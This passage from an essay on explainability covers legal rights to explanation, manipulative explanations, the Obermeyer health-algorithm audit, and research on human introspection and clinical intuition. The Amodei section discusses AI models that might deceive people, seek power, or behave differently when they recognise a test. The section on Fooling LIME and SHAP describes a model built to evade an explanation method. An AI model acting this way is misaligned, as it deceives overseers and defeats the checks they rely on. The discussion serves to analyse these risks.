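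Explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. Their intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 when they were told how the AI worked, and 4.33 when they were told how it had reached its recommendation.

Whether this is good for the people involved depends on whether the rulings were right. Appeals take time and money, so someone with a hopeless case is better off accepting the result. Suppose a court rules against 100 people and is wrong about 20 of them. A helpful explanation would make the 80 less likely to appeal and the 20 more likely. This is the same problem as appropriate reliance, and the average effect on appeals can't show whether an explanation has solved it.

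Explaining how an AI system works in general reduced litigants' intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93 points for explaining the recommendation itself. This is concerning because a general explanation contains nothing about the litigant's own case, so it gives them no way to judge whether the ruling was correct. Most of the effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on people learning that the decision against them was sound. In the study, feeling respected was the strongest link between explanations and trust, accounting for 61% to 72% of the relationship.

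Feeling respected has value in itself. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, distinguish two reasons for letting litigants challenge a decision: challenges correct errors, and the opportunity respects people's dignity. An explanation could make litigants feel respected while leaving more errors uncorrected. But the participants only imagined a ruling, and people with a real case, real losses and a lawyer might be harder to placate.

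### The case against a right to explanation

In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify four purposes of the legal requirement that officials and judges give reasons. The requirement is meant to make decisions better and fairer, help people challenge them, respect the autonomy of everyone involved, and strengthen the authority of whoever decides.

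Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that the first purpose depends on the decision maker being human. A judge who must write down reasons thinks more slowly and carefully, worries about what colleagues will say, and may change the decision if no good reasons come to mind. These pressures don't apply to a model, and its output is already fixed when a post hoc explanation is produced. They also doubt that a model's explanation can respect people's autonomy as a human's reasons do, or that it counts as an explanation in the legal sense, which normally includes some justification. The remaining purpose is authority, since explanations are very good at making decisions acceptable. Without the other three purposes, this is dangerous, because companies can use explanations to manipulate people. They conclude that a right to explanation may sometimes do people more harm than good.

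The argument about pressure leaves out the people who choose and build the model. A lender that knows it must tell applicants the grounds for its decisions has a reason to avoid grounds it would be ashamed of. BEUC expects Article 86 to have this deterrent effect but offers no evidence of how strong it is. The argument about challenging decisions also seems too sweeping. CK could have made good use of an accurate statement of which data had counted against her, even without any justification. But the warning about authority still holds, and it applies to accurate explanations as well as false ones.

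Suppose a third lender uses the same formula as the first but takes off 6 points for anyone who lives in a certain district. An applicant from the district has an income of 50,000 and no missed payments, and scores 2 × 5 − 6 = 4, one point short. The lender writes that an income of 55,000 would have been enough. This is true, since 2 × 5.5 − 6 = 5, but the lender doesn't mention that the applicant would have scored 10 at an address outside the district.

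The lender could do the same with an attribution. This applicant loses all 6 points because of the district when compared with an applicant who has the same record but lives elsewhere. But if the lender compares them with the average applicant from their own district, who has an income of 60,000, no missed payments and a score of 6, the gap is 2 points, all due to income, and the district contributes 0. Every number in the letter would be correct, yet the applicant would have no reason to suspect that their address mattered. If most people in the district belong to one ethnic group, the letter could conceal unlawful discrimination.

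A company can also design a model to deceive an explanation method. LIME alters its inputs at random, which often produces records unlike any real person's. Slack and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) by building a model that decided by race when a record looked real and by an irrelevant fact when it looked artificial. LIME's explanations then pointed to the irrelevant fact, even though the model judged every real person by race.

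A refused applicant has only one application and one letter, so they can do little about any of this. An outsider who could submit many applications to the third lender's model would quickly find the penalty by changing only the address.

### A biased health algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) is the best-known audit of this kind, and it didn't require looking inside the model. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Patients with the highest risk scores got more attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital.

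The researchers compared patients who had received the same score from the algorithm. At the score where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. They calculated that removing this difference would have raised the share of enrolled patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

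The bias arose because the algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. The algorithm predicted costs accurately for both groups, as its developers had trained it to do. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%, which is good evidence that predicting cost alone had caused most of it.

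Explaining individual scores would probably not have exposed the bias. The algorithm didn't use race as an input, so an attribution couldn't have assigned any part of a score to race. A Black patient with a low score might have learned that it reflected few hospital visits and low past spending, which sounds like a sensible reason to expect little need for care. The researchers found the bias only by comparing the two groups on a measure of health that the algorithm hadn't been trained to predict.

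The study shows that outsiders can establish that a model is unfair, and even why, without following its calculation. Besides the scores, the researchers needed to know what the algorithm predicted and to have detailed health records to compare with its output. The people with the strongest reason to investigate often have neither. A right to an explanation of one's own score wouldn't provide this information, but a right for independent researchers to examine the system's data might.

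### Amodei's case for looking inside

An audit like this finds harm that has already happened and left traces in the records. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more concerned with harm that powerful AI systems might do in future. The argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* runs as follows:

1. Developers grow generative AI systems more than they build them, so they don't know in any detail why a model makes its choices.
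2. This kind of training could give a model tendencies that nobody intended, such as deceiving people or seeking power.
3. Developers who don't understand a model's mechanisms can't predict such tendencies and struggle to rule them out.
4. Watching how the model behaves is not a reliable substitute, because deceit is the very thing they are looking for. Amodei compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.
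5. Opacity also makes it hard to prove that the danger is real, since nobody can catch a model in the middle of a deceitful thought. The dispute then rests on theoretical arguments, which some people find compelling and others find laughable.

Amodei concludes that people need reliable ways to see inside AI models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful. He suggests that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and calls it basically unacceptable for humanity to know nothing about how they work. Anthropic has a commercial interest, which Amodei acknowledges, because it hopes to sell interpretability to industries that need explanations.

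The argument depends mostly on the step from the third premise to the fourth. Shen's view is that people can evaluate a model by running it as often as they like, which assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A lender's formula does, and so did the health algorithm, but language models that recognise a test may not. The case for looking inside is therefore much stronger for these models than for credit scores. It still depends on the second premise, which covers only whether training could produce such tendencies, not how likely this is.

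The fifth premise now looks too strong. The 2026 cybersecurity incidents gave the public evidence of harmful behaviour outside a staged experiment, and that evidence came mainly from records of what the models had done. But the argument is about models that hide their actions, and records of those models would be less useful.

Despite this urgency, Amodei thought in April 2025 that it made no sense for governments to require companies to inspect their models in this way, because the methods were so immature that it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly. He also favoured controls on AI chip exports to China, partly to give interpretability research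 time to catch up.

The objection to a mandate still holds in December 2026. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, but its team doesn't yet trust its monitors as the main safeguard. If a law required an inspection that misses most hidden objectives, a company could pass it and present the result as proof of safety. Smith warns about this kind of symbolic compliance in public services, where officials may mistake paperwork for evidence that a system obeys the law. But the objection applies only to inspecting a model's internal workings. It gives governments no reason to delay requiring companies to open their records and data to outside auditors, who can already use them.

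## How well do people know the reasons for their own decisions?

Psychologists have spent decades testing whether people can fully explain their own decisions. They have found that people can very accurately describe how they made some decisions but can hardly describe how they made others, and that a person's confidence is a poor guide to how accurate their description is.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

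*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

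In another experiment, the same researchers had 81 students memorise pairs of words, some of which hinted at answers to later questions. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such hints, the share of students who gave the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the word pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

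Some of these reasons may have been true. Without a hint, 10% of students gave the expected word, so about half of those who gave it after a hint would have done so anyway, and may well have thought of it because their mothers used that detergent. Nisbett and Wilson concede that the hints may have been only part of the cause. When they asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. But for some words nobody agreed, and for others far more students agreed than the hints could have influenced.

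People also cite factors that had no effect. In a third experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Cutting a passage about the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the scene. Yet 86% of those who read the passage said it had increased the scene's emotional impact.

### Guesses by outsiders

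Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer questions about their own reasons by judging what a plausible cause would be. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may be relying on general knowledge about why people enjoy parties. If so, an outsider who knows only the circumstances should give much the same answer.

Nisbett and a colleague, Bellows, tested this prediction. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor and judged how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was. The researchers varied five facts: whether the file described her as attractive, as having excellent grades, as having spilled coffee at the interview and as having been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. They compared groups to calculate how much each fact had actually affected each judgment. The readers then said how much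 they thought each fact had affected their judgments, and outsiders who had not seen the file guessed at the same effects.

The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Judgment | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

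The readers accurately reported what had affected their judgment of the applicant's intelligence, but the outsiders' guesses were also accurate, correlating 0.98 with the real effects. This agreement can't show where the readers' reports came from, because any two accurate answers will agree. The other judgments are better evidence for Nisbett and Wilson's view, since readers and outsiders made similar mistakes about them. But each correlation covers only five facts, so one unusual fact could change it a lot.

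*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that comparing participants with observers is a confounded test. It also argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their own data may reflect "demand characteristics", which are cues about the answer an experimenter expects. Nisbett and Wilson had already acknowledged that students might have said the crib passage moved them because the question seemed to call for it, and that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

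### What Nisbett and Wilson claimed

People often cite Nisbett and Wilson as having shown that people don't know their own minds. Their actual thesis is narrower:

1. People often can't report accurately how particular things affected their judgments, choices and other inferences.
2. When people give such reports, they may not be consulting a memory of how they decided. They may instead be applying theories about what causes what.
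3. Their reports are sometimes correct, but only because the theory happens to fit the case, and not because they have observed their own thinking.

The last claim goes furthest beyond the evidence, because a person and an outsider could give the same correct report but reach it in different ways.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a lot about themselves, including their own history, what they are paying attention to and what they currently sense. They also accepted that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than any observer does. But on their view, people lack access to the process that produces these things. One acquaintance, asked how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, replied that he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. He was probably right about that step, but his answer doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's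 surname.

### Swapped photographs

The stockings experiment showed that position influenced shoppers as a group, but not which shoppers it influenced, so it couldn't prove that any one person's explanation was false. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) complain that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet nobody was continuing its experimental work.

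In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), members of the same group had already described a way to show that an individual was mistaken. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph. After the participant chose, the experimenter laid the photographs down, slid the hidden photograph of the rejected face across the table, using a sleeve to conceal the switch, and asked why the participant had chosen it.

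The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly. The other 118 noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when swaps they identified afterwards are included. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces looked very different. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice swaps "choice blindness".

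Some people justified their choice by a feature that only the face they had not chosen had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. If they meant what they said, this was confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, for instance praising a smile when the woman in the photograph now in front of them looked solemn. Many reasons were too general to tie to either face.

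Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as emotional, detailed and confident as the others, so listeners can't identify a confabulated reason by how it sounds. Johansson and colleagues suggest that, on a radical reading, confabulation may be normal even when nobody has swapped anything. The similarity alone doesn't establish this, because confabulated explanations could resemble accurate ones.

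### Did people really fail to notice?

*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that researchers have replicated the effect in many areas, including consumer preferences, moral decisions and people's descriptions of their own symptoms. In some later studies, people came to prefer the option they had defended by mistake. But most of these experiments relied on participants to report the swap, and someone who notices it may say nothing.

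Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this possibility on a computer. Afterwards they told everyone about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. In an experiment with 41 people and colour photographs, participants identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not mentioned at the time. Many had thought that they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Ten people never mentioned a swap, and eight of them said they had given reasons for pictures they knew they hadn't chosen, so those eight weren't confabulating.

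The results were less clear with black-and-white faces like those in the original experiment. The 23 people who saw these later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not mentioned, or 29%. However, people are bad at remembering unfamiliar faces, and these people picked out only 53% of the swaps they had pointed out aloud. They also wrongly picked about 9% of the pairs that nobody had swapped. If they had silently noticed half of the 68 swaps and remembered them as well as the ones they pointed out, they would have picked about 0.5 × 53% + 0.5 × 9% = 31%, which is close to the actual 29%. So they may have noticed roughly half of the swaps they didn't mention.

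People's pupils also widened after swaps they didn't mention. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign of surprise, though it can't prove that people were conscious of the swaps.

Choice blindness is therefore probably less common than the 2005 figures suggest, but it probably does occur. Many of the original participants were surprised to learn about the trick, and some had trouble believing it. The effect seems to weaken when people know and care about the options. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of the swaps.

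### The right question at the right time

In the stockings and photograph experiments, people explained their choices after making them. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that when and how people are asked about their thinking matters a great deal. On their account, people can report whatever they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. If asked about something they never attended to, they have no memory of it and must infer an answer.

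A researcher can therefore learn more by asking people to think aloud while they work. Someone multiplying 36 by 24 might say "720", then "144", then "864", and these would be real steps in the calculation. Later explanations are less reliable because memories fade and people who repeat similar tasks start to do them automatically. Researchers also tend to ask general questions, such as how someone did a whole series of tasks, which encourage people to piece together a theory.

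Ericsson and Simon accept Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people who explained their motives afterwards were no more accurate than observers, but they object to dismissing all verbal reports because of it. Thinking aloud reveals the steps people attend to, but it too can miss other influences. A shopper who thought aloud in front of the stockings would probably have talked about the fabric and never mentioned position.

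*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) questioned whether tests of awareness had asked the right questions at the right time. In the stockings study, for example, Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may have looked from left to right and held off choosing the pairs they saw first. A shopper who did this, and took the last pair because nothing earlier had stood out, could honestly deny that its place on the table mattered. The order of inspection would have mattered, but the interviewers didn't ask about that.

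A stricter test of choice blindness would make people say, after every choice, whether the photograph they were shown was the one they had picked. Johansson and colleagues accept that this would probably have revealed more detections, but say they wanted to imitate ordinary life, where nobody has a reason to check for swaps.

In *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, a response to commentators, Shanks and Newell challenge the common belief that unconscious influences often bias decisions. The stocking study can't settle how often this happens, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong.

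### Choosing a home

When people compare options feature by feature, they know a lot about how they choose. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked Americans to make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes. A table described each home by nine features, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each feature. The researchers separately calculated the feature weights that best fitted each person's choices.

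Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and each feature has a score from 0 to 1. One home scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and the other scores 0.4 and 0.9:

- Larger home: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.715
- Home with the better kitchen: 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.48

This person takes the larger home. After 100 such choices, the researchers can estimate how much weight the person gives each feature without asking, and then check whether the person describes those weights correctly. The researchers also allowed for shortcuts, such as choosing based on a single feature. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone weighs and adds up all the features, but only 40% of these participants did.

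In two studies of homes, the weights people said they gave each feature correlated on average at 0.80 and 0.86 with the weights inferred from their choices. In a study of films, the average was 0.57. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes, their mean guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. About half the participants in the home studies used only one feature, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at identifying their shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% described their method entirely correctly, compared with 17% expected by chance.

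Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants' reports therefore met the standard Nisbett and Wilson had proposed, that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Participants with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which suggests that they were not relying on memories of similar choices.

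The conditions were favourable, though, because the table named every feature and the researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing. They didn't test whether people would notice an influence that the table didn't list, such as position. The results are therefore compatible with those of the stockings experiment, because people can know how they weighed the features they compared and still miss something else that affected them.

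A student thesis on food choices had a much less favourable result. Farber (2026) found that only 12.9% of 471 people correctly named the factor that had mattered most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among nine factors. But each person made only 27 choices. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed that measuring how much weight one person gives each factor takes a large number of choices. Much of the mismatch between people's answers and their inferred weights in the thesis could therefore come from errors in those weights.

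### Which self-reports to believe

People can reliably say what they feel, want or intend, describe the steps of a task as they do it, and report how they weighed features they deliberately compared. They can also be accurate when there is a clear rule for what should count and they get regular feedback on whether they follow it. For example, Nisbett and Wilson say that university admissions officers should know roughly how much weight they give to different parts of an application. They think such people are remembering the rule rather than observing their own thinking, but the report is useful either way. Expert intuition is a harder case because there may be no rule to remember.

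People's reports about how order, surroundings and other people affect their decisions deserve much less trust. Latané and Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. They asked participants in every way they could think of whether the other people had affected them, and the participants consistently denied it.

A sincere explanation can still be wrong, because people can believe an inferred reason as firmly as a remembered one. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people feel sure of a cause when it is easy to recall, is plausible, has few alternatives and has accompanied the same result before. A cause can meet all these conditions without having had any effect this time. In the 2005 photograph experiment, 84% of the people who noticed no swaps said they would have noticed a swap. Morris and colleagues found that people's accuracy ranged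 from near perfect to worse than chance, and that those who rated themselves as more insightful were not reliably more accurate.

A fluent and vivid account of one's own thinking can leave out the main cause. In 1931 the psychologist Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Most then thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, described thinking of swinging across a river and picturing monkeys in trees. The professor may have pictured the monkeys, but Maier had moved the cord just before the professor found the solution.

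Detail in a person's account of their own thinking is useful when someone can check it. Ericsson and Simon compare two people who have just solved a problem. When the researcher asks whether they broke it into smaller goals, one says yes, which anyone could say. The other immediately names particular goals that suit the problem and fit other evidence of how they solved it, which would be hard to do without remembering the goals. The fit with other evidence is essential, because people in the photograph experiment gave equally detailed reasons for choices they had never made.

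## Why are clinicians trusted when they cannot say how they know?

A doctor can examine a feverish child, find nothing alarming and still feel that something is wrong. The doctor can't give a reason for the feeling, whereas the shoppers who chose between identical stockings gave reasons that missed what had influenced them. Many parents would still want the doctor to act on the feeling. Doing so makes sense if such feelings are right often enough, or if something else protects the child when the doctor is wrong.

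### A feeling that something is wrong

*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) measured how useful such feelings are. In 2004, family doctors and community paediatricians in Flanders, Belgium, saw 3,890 children and teenagers who had been ill for no more than five days. At the end of each consultation, before any test results arrived, the doctor recorded whether the history and examination suggested a serious illness, and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they did not know why. The researchers counted "unsure" answers about gut feeling as yes. Twenty-one of the children were later admitted to hospital with a serious infection, most often pneumonia.

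The doctors had judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill. Six of these turned out to have a serious infection.

| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling | 2 | 44 |
| No gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 |

Doctors had a gut feeling about 2 of the 6 seriously ill children (33.3%) and 44 of the 3,363 others (1.3%), so they were about 25 times as likely to have one about a seriously ill child. This estimate is very uncertain because only six children were seriously ill, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82.

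Even so, 44 of the 46 gut feelings were false alarms. The feeling raised the chance of a serious infection from about 0.2% to about 4%, which is too low to justify an operation but is a good reason to look again. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend that a doctor with such a feeling examine the child fully, consult someone more experienced and tell the parents what to watch for. The doctor's unexplained judgment therefore starts an investigation but doesn't settle anything by itself. Doctors don't always follow it up, though. They failed to refer nine of the 21 seriously ill children at the first visit, despite having a gut feeling about four of those nine.

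The researchers also looked for what prompted a gut feeling when the examination was reassuring. If parents said this illness was different from earlier ones, the odds of a gut feeling were about 36 times as high. Convulsions, weight loss, drowsiness, changed breathing and not laughing also made it more likely, while the child's temperature made no detectable difference. The parents' influence may be exaggerated, because the researchers had told the doctors in advance that a gut feeling might come from a mother's unusual anxiety. Together, the recorded cues accounted for only about a third of the variation in gut feelings.

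Gut feeling was less informative in a hospital emergency department in Riga. Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, studied 162 feverish children there, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. Doctors had a gut feeling that something was wrong with half of these 46 and about 16% of the rest, a ratio of only 3.1. In 21 of the 23 cases where the feeling was right, the doctor had also noted a recognised warning sign such as shortness of breath, so the feeling added little. The department had already sent the mildest cases elsewhere, which probably made the remaining children harder to tell apart. Feeling reassured was more informative. Doctors felt sure that 46 children had an illness that would pass, and were wrong about two.

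### Knowing more than one can tell

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in skilled performance but can't fully put into words. The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". The website Knowledge Jump quotes his example of a familiar face, which we can pick out among a million others without being able to say how.

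The definition requires skilled performance because prejudices and lucky guesses can also feel like knowledge that is hard to express. A doctor's gut feeling that a child is sick counts as knowledge only if such feelings predict illness better than chance. Researchers can check this by following up the children, but the doctor can't tell by introspection.

Tacit knowledge can sometimes be put into words. In 1993 Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter described interviews with nurses who cared for newborns in intensive care. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, recount that these nurses could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't describe how. The interviewers then took them through particular cases and drew out a range of cues. Some had not appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were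 the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme.

*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) describes such interviews in more detail. The 19 nurses interviewed cared for babies at risk of necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease that killed 20% to 40% of the babies who developed it. Each nurse recalled a baby in whom they had correctly suspected the disease. The interviewer drew up a timeline and asked what the nurse had noticed, suspected and done at each point. The nurse then described a case where their suspicion had been wrong, and another where they had missed the early signs.

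Textbooks mostly listed the signs of the disease without separating early ones from late ones. From the interviews, Militello put together something much more useful:

- One or two early bowel signs, such as a swelling belly or traces of blood in the stool, make a nurse start to suspect the disease and watch for more.
- Two or more early bowel signs together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, usually make the nurse alert a doctor or senior nurse.
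- Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured belly, makes the nurse alert a doctor immediately.

This is nearly as explicit as Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests, but it doesn't capture everything the nurses knew. One of the infection signs is the "look of the baby", and a new nurse would have to learn what that means at the bedside. Militello was surprised that the five less experienced nurses used much the same strategies as the 14 experts. She suggests that two years in the job may be enough to learn them, but the interviews may instead have missed what makes the best nurses better.

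Nisbett and Wilson found that people often explain their past judgments badly, so Kahneman and Klein treat the interviews as evidence from which researchers can infer how a judgment came about. Researchers can separately test whether a cue predicts infection by recording it in new babies and seeing which of them fall ill, but Militello didn't do this.

### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

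Daniel Kahneman spent much of a career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and other experts whose intuition served them well. When they worked together on the question, they expected to disagree but mostly didn't. Both would trust a professional's intuition only under two conditions:

1. The environment is regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next.
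2. The professional has had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

The conditions follow from Herbert Simon's view that intuition is simply recognition. A cue brings back something stored in memory, so a nurse recognises a sick baby much as anyone might notice that a friend looks tired. A baby who is about to become seriously ill probably shows early signs that a nurse can learn to recognise. Even decades of experience can't teach anyone to do the same with share prices, because there are probably no public signs of where a price will go next. If there were, traders would already have acted on them.

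Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected the patients and his predictions came true.

A professional's confidence is no substitute for these conditions. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt certain he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as certain about each new candidate.

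The Flemish doctors meet the first condition reasonably well but the second less clearly. Only about one sick child in 185 had a serious infection, and the University of Oxford's *Doctors' gut feeling should not be ignored* notes that vaccination has reduced doctors' experience of such infections. They may not need much. Van den Bruel and colleagues cite research suggesting that gut feeling depends mostly on knowing what is normal, and doctors see mildly ill children every day. Yet experienced doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate than those of their juniors, which counts against the idea that practice builds the skill. Experienced doctors also had fewer gut feelings, perhaps because they had learned to include the same cues in their ordinary assessment.

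The two conditions apply to tasks, not to people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that listed physicians and nurses both among the professions with expertise and among those without it, because they were good at some tasks and bad at others. A doctor who is excellent at recognising pneumonia may have no special ability to predict how long a patient will stay in a psychiatric hospital. Patients rarely know the limits of a doctor's skill, and the doctor may not know them either.

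### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with predictions from simple statistical formulas. The studies covered outcomes such as success in education and reoffending. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every study.

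Later research has mostly supported this. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas and similar methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Kahneman and Klein counted 63 studies in which the formula was more accurate, eight in which the clinicians were, and 65 with no real difference. Some of the formulas' largest advantages were in medicine, including the diagnosis of throat infections and gut disorders.

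People often judge the same case differently on different days. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg showed how this inconsistency reduces accuracy, using the judgments of 29 clinicians who had decided from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He estimated how much weight each clinician gave each of the test's 11 scales, and turned those weights into a formula. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used only the clinician's own weights, but applied them the same way every time.

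Goldberg's result also shows that an outsider can sometimes write a useful formula for an expert's judgments without asking the expert anything. The formula doesn't necessarily describe how the clinician thinks, just as a simple model that imitates a black box doesn't necessarily describe how the black box works.

Kahneman and Klein think formulas do best where the cues are weak, because statistics can detect small regularities that people miss. They don't conclude that clinicians are incompetent, and none of the studies clearly showed clinicians overlooking a strong cue that the formula had used. A formula also needs the right list of facts, a measurable outcome and plenty of similar past cases. It can't take account of a child not laughing unless somebody has recorded it. Doctors could record their gut feelings too, and a formula could then combine what they noticed with temperature and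 breathing rate.

This research is evidence against the idea that clinicians deserve trust because their intuition is exceptionally accurate. It doesn't favour black boxes either, because the formulas that beat the clinicians were often weighted sums, which are about as easy to explain as any model can be.

### What stands behind a clinician

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024), a paper by intensive-care doctors and computer scientists, says that crucial everyday decisions, such as whether to admit a patient to intensive care, often have an inexplicable element that comes from intuition or hidden bias. It adds that doctors use drugs and scanners without fully understanding them, much as London argues.

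In *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence* (2025), infectious-disease specialists Giacobbe and Marelli and their colleagues argue that a doctor can reasonably assume that another doctor's unspoken reasoning resembles their own, because both are human, but can't assume this about a machine. An experienced doctor might therefore catch an AI system's mistakes even if the system made fewer mistakes overall, though they say researchers still need to test this. Doctors who reason alike can also miss the same things. The Flemish doctors were less likely to have a gut feeling about children with diarrhoea, although it can be an early symptom of sepsis, and a colleague with the same habit wouldn't have corrected them.

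Interviews suggest that understanding a system's reasoning is only one of several things people want. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) combines 44 studies based on interviews and focus groups. Patients at a Dutch hospital wanted proof that the technology worked, someone to be accountable for it, and personal contact. At an American hospital that already used AI to detect sepsis, clinicians were generally willing to trust it without fully understanding it. People trust doctors for similar reasons, and some of these have equivalents for AI systems.

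**Training.** Patients can infer a lot from a medical degree, because everyone who has one has studied the same basic subjects and practised under supervision. A doctor who can treat pneumonia almost certainly knows that asthma makes it more dangerous. The pneumonia models predicted deaths well but had learned that asthma makes it less dangerous. Abgrall and colleagues want clinicians to find out where a model's training data came from and whether it suits their own patients. This is useful, but clinicians still wouldn't know what the model had learned from the data.

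A licence shows that an independent body considers a doctor competent, and the body can withdraw it. The nearest equivalent for AI is regulatory approval as a medical device, which typically covers one product for a stated use. A doctor's licence covers a much wider range of work, partly because the public expects doctors to notice when a case is beyond them. Kahneman and Klein consider this ability a mark of expertise. Developers can imitate it by having a model output an uncertainty estimate and pass difficult cases to a person, but someone has to test whether the estimates are high for the cases the model is likely to get wrong.

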